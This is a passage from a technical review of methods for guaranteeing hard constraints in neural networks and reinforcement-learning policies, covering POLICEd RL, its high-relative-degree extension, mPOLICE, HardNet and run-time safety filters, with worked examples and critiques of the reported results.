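| PPO-Barrier | 100 | 86.2 | 86.2 |
| CPO | 2.0 | 2.0 | 89.9 |
| TD3 | 75.8 | 12.0 | 28.4 |
| TD3, no violation penalty | 99.8 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| POLICEd RL, no violation penalty | 48.0 | 41.6 | 41.6 |

POLICEd RL trained its own policy with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. CPO treats safety as a soft constraint, and PPO-Barrier learns a function meant to certify which states are safe. CPO's 89.9% is less impressive because its arm hardly ever reached the target.

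The last row shows that a policy can be affine in the buffer and still be unsafe. Without the penalty, the network was still exactly affine there, but the arm entered the forbidden zone in most episodes. POLICE makes the repulsion condition easy to check, and the penalty pushes the policy towards meeting it.

The comparison with other methods is less clear than the authors suggest. They write that their policy leads by a "40% margin" in reaching the target without violations, but its lead over PPO-Barrier is 7.2 percentage points. They also write that removing the penalty was "vastly detrimental" to both POLICEd RL and TD3, but TD3 had fewer violations and reached the target more often without the penalty. The training of TD3 with the penalty probably went wrong, which makes it a weak baseline.

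The theorem also doesn't fully cover this experiment. It deals with one inequality, Cs ≤ d, that applies everywhere, and no single inequality of this kind describes the outside of a box. The hand could approach the forbidden zone from any side, but according to the coordinates in the paper's appendix, the buffer extends 0.04 units above the zone, 0.01 units beyond each side and not at all below it. The 100% is therefore best read as a measurement rather than a guarantee. With no violations in 500 episodes, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

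### What the robot guarantee depends on

The theorem gives a much stronger guarantee than a penalty does, but only if the robot's motion is deterministic and the robot stays within the range of states that the user has specified.

The allowance ε is harder to handle. The authors estimate it by fitting an affine model to sampled movements, but a finite sample can miss the state where the fit is worst, so the estimate can be too low, and then the guarantee fails. POLICE removes the need to sample the policy between the vertices, but the user still has to sample the robot's motion there. The authors recommend overestimating ε, which is safe but makes the repulsion condition harder to meet.

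Given an affine model of the robot and simple limits on its actions, a linear program can quickly determine whether there is an affine policy on the buffer that meets the condition, but training is not guaranteed to find one. Bouvier writes that this was not a problem in their experiments. They made training easier by starting with a buffer of size zero and enlarging it gradually, and by starting about one episode in ten inside the buffer.

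The guarantee doesn't apply until the policy meets the condition, so a robot could break the rule while it is still learning. In the arm experiment, the simulator blocked any move into the forbidden zone during training and left the arm where it was. A physical robot would need some other protection.

The remaining condition is that the action must directly affect the rate of change of Cs. A constrained quantity's relative degree is the number of times one must differentiate it before the action appears, so here it must be 1. A limit on position has relative degree 1 if the controller sets the robot's velocity. If the controller sets only the acceleration, the relative degree is 2, and the robot may reach the buffer moving too fast to stop.

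### Braking before the limit

A few months later, *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) extended the method to relative degrees of 2 and above. The extended method lets the robot enter the buffer while still moving towards the limit, and makes it brake on the way.

Let y be the constrained quantity, with limit y_max, and let the buffer begin at y_min. For relative degree 2, the buffer includes a speed limit that falls in a straight line to zero as y approaches y_max:

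ẏ ≤ β(y_max − y), with β = ẏ_max / (y_max − y_min),

where ẏ_max is the highest speed allowed on entry. Inside the buffer, the policy has to brake hard enough that ÿ ≤ −βẏ. As before, POLICE makes the policy affine on the buffer, and the user checks a stricter condition at the vertices, ÿ ≤ −2ε − βẏ. The extra term βẏ is itself affine in the state, so the averaging argument still works.

To see why this is enough, consider the quantity ẏ + βy. Its rate of change is ÿ + βẏ, which is at most zero, so it can't increase. It starts below βy_max if the robot enters within the speed limit, and it stays below, which means that the robot keeps to the speed limit all the way. The remaining distance to the limit then satisfies

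y_max − y(t) ≥ (y_max − y(t₀))e^(−β(t − t₀)),

where t₀ is the time of entry. The distance can shrink towards zero but never reach it.

In the pole-balancing task, the limit is now on the angle itself, θ ≤ 0.2 radians. The controller's push on the cart affects the pole's angular acceleration, so the relative degree is 2. The buffer starts at 0.1 radians with a maximum speed of 1 radian per second, which gives β = 10 and a speed limit of 2 − 10θ. The buffer is a triangle in the plane of angle and angular speed, and the cart's position and speed range over a rectangle, so the buffer has 3 × 4 = 12 vertices. With an estimated ε of 0.53, the required angular acceleration ranges from −1.06 radians per second squared where the pole is still to −11.06 where it is tipping fastest.

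In the simulations, none of the POLICEd trajectories that entered the buffer passed 0.2 radians, while some from an ordinary policy did. The guarantee covers only a pole that enters the buffer within the speed limit, since no controller can stop one that arrives too fast. It also no longer holds if the cart leaves its specified range of positions and speeds, and the theorem doesn't ensure that the cart stays in that range.

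The other demonstration is a simplified space shuttle landing, in which the policy controls the angle between the shuttle and the oncoming air. This angle affects the motion nonlinearly, so standard control barrier functions, a common safety tool in control theory, can't handle the problem directly. The shuttle starts at 500 feet, travelling at 300 to 400 feet per second, and must land with a vertical speed of at most 6 feet per second.

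Bouvier and colleagues treat the ground as the limit and start the buffer at 50 feet, with a maximum descent speed of 100 feet per second. This makes β = 2, so the speed limit in feet per second is twice the height in feet. The buffer ends where the descent slows to 6 feet per second, and from there the shuttle can land safely. If the buffer extended to the ground, the constraint would prevent the shuttle from ever landing, because its height would never reach zero. In the trajectories shown, the shuttle always slowed down enough under the POLICEd policy but hit the ground too fast under the ordinary one.

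The braking condition is demanding, though. At a height of 50 feet and a descent speed of 100 feet per second, it requires a deceleration of at least 200 feet per second squared, about six times gravitational acceleration. Bouvier and colleagues show successful trajectories but report neither ε for the shuttle nor the values at the buffer's vertices, so readers can't check whether the theorem's condition held.

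They leave safety during training as an open problem. They also want to enforce several constraints at once, which would require POLICE to handle several regions. Ataei and colleagues developed a method for this the following year.

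## 2025 to 2026: several regions at once, and other ways to guarantee constraints

POLICE handles one constrained region, but many uses need several, a case Balestriero and LeCun left to future work. The robot arm, for example, had to stay out of a box, which requires a buffer on every side the hand could approach from. Simply giving POLICE the vertices of all the regions at once constrains much more of the input space than the user asked for.

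### The convex-hull problem

POLICE gives all the vertices on its list the same activation pattern, so the network is affine on their convex hull, including the gaps between the regions. If the network has one input and the regions are the intervals [0,1] and [2,3], its graph is a single straight line from 0 to 3. It can't have different slopes on the two intervals or curve in the gap.

Ataei and colleagues at Autodesk Research call this the convex hull problem. They point out that running POLICE on one region after another doesn't solve it, because the shifts for a later region can move bends back into earlier ones, so only the last region is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint.

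The mPOLICE method gives each region its own activation pattern. For any two regions, at least one unit is then positive on one and negative on the other, so the network can bend between them.

They argue that shifting biases is not enough to do this. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is wx + b, with w > 0, and it must be at least zero on [0,1] and at most zero on [2,3]. At x = 0, the first requirement gives b ≥ 0. At x = 3, the second gives b ≤ −3w, which is negative, so no bias satisfies both.

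This proof depends on which interval gets which sign. If the unit is negative on [0,1] and positive on [2,3], any bias between −2w and −w works. The argument for changing the weights is better with two or more inputs. A unit's pre-activations might be −1, 1, 1 and 3 at the corners of one square, and −3, −1, −1 and 1 at the corners of another. Majority votes would put the squares on opposite sides of zero, but this would require raising the bias by at least 1 for the first square and lowering it by at least 1 for the second. A method that changed only biases would have to go against one of the votes and use another unit to separate the squares.

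### How mPOLICE works

mPOLICE has three steps:

1. For each region, choose every unit's sign, using either a majority vote or the average pre-activation at the region's vertices.
2. If two regions have the same signs throughout the network, flip a few signs for one of them, usually in units whose pre-activations are closest to zero.
3. In each layer, make the smallest change to the weights and biases that gives every vertex its assigned signs.

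Finding the best signs for the whole network at once is NP-hard, so the first two steps are rules of thumb. The third is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that solvers handle well. For each unit, it minimises

‖Δw‖² + (Δb)², subject to sᵢ[(w + Δw)·v + b + Δb] ≥ δ

for every vertex v of every region i, where sᵢ is the unit's sign on region i and δ is a margin.

Even the smallest change can be drastic. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is simply x, and the program has to make it positive on [0,1] and negative on [2,3] with a margin of 0.1. The solution is 0.3 − 0.2x:

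| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The slope has changed sign and shrunk to a fifth of its original size. Ataei and colleagues also allow a margin of zero, but in this example the smallest change would then set both the weight and the bias to zero. That would satisfy every inequality, but the unit would no longer separate any inputs.

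Some sign assignments are impossible whatever the weights. With one input, a first-layer pre-activation is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once, so no first-layer unit can be positive, negative and positive again on three consecutive intervals. Voting would never produce this assignment in the first layer, because the votes reflect the signs of an existing straight line. But step 2 could produce it by taking a unit that was positive on all three intervals and flipping its sign on the middle one. Flipping the sign on an outer interval instead would avoid the problem in this case. Ataei and colleagues don't say what happens when the program has no solution.

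Unlike POLICE, mPOLICE doesn't apply its correction at every training step. In one regression example, the correction ran every 50 epochs during 3,000 epochs of training, and once more at the end. Training can undo the correction between runs, so the guarantee applies to the finished network, not to the network at every training step. The last correction can also worsen the fit.

### What the mPOLICE experiments show

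The earlier sine experiment is a fairly easy test. One of its two constraints required the output to be at most −0.5 between 4π/3 and 7π/4, but the sine stays below −0.7 there, so any accurate fit would already satisfy it. The other required the output to equal sin(π/3) everywhere between π/3 and 3π/4.

An exact sine would miss that value by 0.159 at the right-hand end. That error squared is 0.0253, close to the violation of 0.025971 that Ataei and colleagues report before enforcement, so their measure seems to be a sum of squared errors at the endpoints. If so, the final violation of 0.000765 still allows an error of almost 0.03 at an endpoint.

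They also approximated a non-convex region with two squares separated by about ten times the computer's rounding precision. The network is affine on each square but can bend in the gap between them. This might suit robot control, where a robot moving in discrete steps would skip over the gap. They leave reinforcement learning to future work.

The finished network takes no longer to run than an ordinary one, and enforcement added 5 to 25% to training time in the examples tested. But the timing tests used only two regions and small networks, with up to 64 units per layer and 8 layers, and the time for each correction rose rapidly with width and depth. By comparison, Balestriero and LeCun timed POLICE on layers of 4,096 units.

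### Correcting the output instead

Other researchers have left the inside of the network alone and corrected its output. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, handle rules of the form l(x) ≤ G(x)y ≤ u(x), where y is the output and the user supplies the matrix G and the limits l and u for every input x. They add a final layer that replaces y with

y′ = y + G⁺[ReLU(l − Gy) − ReLU(Gy − u)], where G⁺ = Gᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹.

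Since GG⁺ is the identity, multiplying by G gives

Gy′ = Gy + ReLU(l − Gy) − ReLU(Gy − u).

The layer raises any component of Gy below its lower limit to that limit, lowers any component above its upper limit to that limit, and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if the first output must be at least as large as the second, the layer changes (3, 5) to (4, 4). The inverse in G⁺ exists only if the rows of G are linearly independent, so G can't have more rows than there are outputs.

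In one experiment, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2, where the output had to avoid certain areas. HardNet had no violations and a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for an ordinary network and 2.36 for one trained with a penalty. HardNet took 0.88 milliseconds to run on the test set, and the ordinary network took 0.14.

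They list POLICE in a comparison of methods but don't test it. HardNet can enforce a known law A\*x + b\* on a region R by setting both limits equal to it there and removing them elsewhere. But this is the patched formula from the first section, with the same jump at the boundary. One could remove the jump by relaxing the limits gradually outside R. If R is the set where gᵢ·x ≤ hᵢ for every face i, the limits could be

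Ax + b ± k Σᵢ ReLU(gᵢ·x − hᵢ), for some k > 0.

The sum is zero on R, so the output there is exactly Ax + b, and the function stays continuous. If training also chooses A and b, this gives the same kind of guarantee as POLICE without a list of vertices. A box in 784 dimensions has 1,568 faces but far too many vertices to list. The drawbacks are some extra computation at run time and a limit, set by k, on how fast the output can depart from Ax + b outside R. Min and Azizan don't propose this construction.

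Another approach blends two predictions. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025), in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, first compute a simple linear rule that satisfies all the constraints for every permitted input. They then mix its output with that of an ordinary network, using just enough of the linear rule to meet the constraints. For example, if the limit is 10 and the network predicts 12 while the linear rule gives 6, then the mixture is two-thirds network and one-third linear rule, which gives 10.

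Constante Flores and colleagues tested this on scheduling power generation, with electricity demand varying by 10 to 40% around its usual level. On the largest grid, the solutions violated none of the 1,044 inequalities and cost on average 1% more than the optimum. They describe their method as significantly faster than a conventional optimiser, but it was so only on the two largest grids. On the smallest, it took 2.1 milliseconds, compared with 0.6 for the optimiser.

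Neither method handles nonlinear constraints, such as keeping a vehicle outside an ellipse. In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) approximate such constraints by linear ones near the current output, correct the output, and repeat. They prove that the violation shrinks towards zero if the constraints are smooth enough and the violated ones don't become nearly redundant. They tested the method on planning a vehicle's path around an obstacle. After 500 corrections per prediction, small violations remained, the largest being 0.058 in the equations of motion. They cite POLICE only in passing.

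### Other guarantees for robots

The POLICEd RL robots needed no supervision once trained. An alternative is to check every command as the robot runs. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) does this by solving a quadratic program at each control step. The solution is the command closest to the policy's that avoids collisions and keeps joint angles, speeds and torques within limits. The user can change these constraints without retraining the policy.

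On a humanoid robot with a policy already trained to avoid violations, the filter reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. In simulation, it reduced them from 3.14 per second to zero. The results differ because the filter relies on a model of the robot. The manufacturer's description was off by more than 8 kilograms, and even the corrected model was imperfect. The calculation took about 0.35 of the 2.5 milliseconds available per step. If the limits conflict, the program has no solution and the guarantee no longer holds. On uneven simulated ground, this happened at rates of about 5% and 11% for the filter's two versions.

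POLICEd RL also left safety during training unsolved. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) address this in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, without needing the robot's equations. They adjust each training update so that a safety measure, such as the probability of a collision during a run, stays below a limit. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability the measure never exceeds the limit by more than a small margin during training. More practice runs shrink the margin but don't remove systematic error in the estimates. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments on a humanoid and a drone didn't meet all the guarantee's assumptions. Even when the guarantee applies, a policy with a 1% limit on the probability of a collision may still collide in one run out of a hundred.

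Cao, Curcio and colleagues (2026), in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, instead test each trained policy on random simulated scenarios until they can bound its probability of failure at a chosen confidence level. This is the same kind of evidence as the POLICEd arm's 500 episodes without a violation, and it applies only to scenarios drawn from the same distribution as those tested.

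| Method | What it constrains | Extra work at run time | What the user must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICE, mPOLICE | Shape of the function on chosen regions | None | Vertices of the regions |
| HardNet | Output for each input | One correction | Linear constraints for every input |
| Decision rules | Output for each input | Safe rule and blending | Linear constraints and a convex set of inputs |
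| HardNet++ | Output for each input | Repeated corrections | Differentiable constraints |
| Run-time filter | Each command | One quadratic program per step | Model of the robot |
| Probabilistic training | Average or probability over whole runs | None | Many practice runs |
| Statistical testing | Probability of failure | None | Simulator and distribution of scenarios |

### Which networks POLICE covers

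Methods that correct the output can work with almost any network. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, enforces linear constraints on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. POLICE is more restrictive because it relies on how each layer bends. ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value bend only at zero, so checking signs is enough for them.

Max-pooling outputs the largest of several numbers, so it bends where a different number becomes the largest. Balestriero and LeCun say their method is also exact for max-pooling, but their algorithm checks signs, which doesn't rule out these bends. For example, x and 1 − x are never negative on the interval from 0 to 1, yet max(x, 1 − x) bends at 0.5. The algorithm should instead check that the same number is largest at every vertex. The averaging argument then shows that it is largest throughout the region. Shifting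 biases often can't enforce this in image networks, because max-pooling usually compares neighbouring positions that share a single bias, and shifting that bias changes all the numbers equally.

The exact result does not cover smooth activation functions. The tanh function, which Cao and colleagues use in their robot policies, is curved on every interval, so changing its bias never makes it exactly affine. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that a probabilistic argument might extend POLICE to such functions, but don't develop one. Transformers also use softmax attention, which averages vectors using weights that depend smoothly on those vectors. The result is generally not affine on any region, regardless of the biases.

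Even with a suitable network, the user has to describe the hazard as a polytope of inputs. This is natural for a robot, whose inputs include joint angles and speeds with known limits. It is much harder for an image classifier, because a convex region that contains two photographs of pedestrians must also contain their average, which is a double exposure. It is harder still for a language model, which converts text into vectors, because people can phrase the same dangerous request in so many ways that a polytope containing them all would probably include many harmless requests too.
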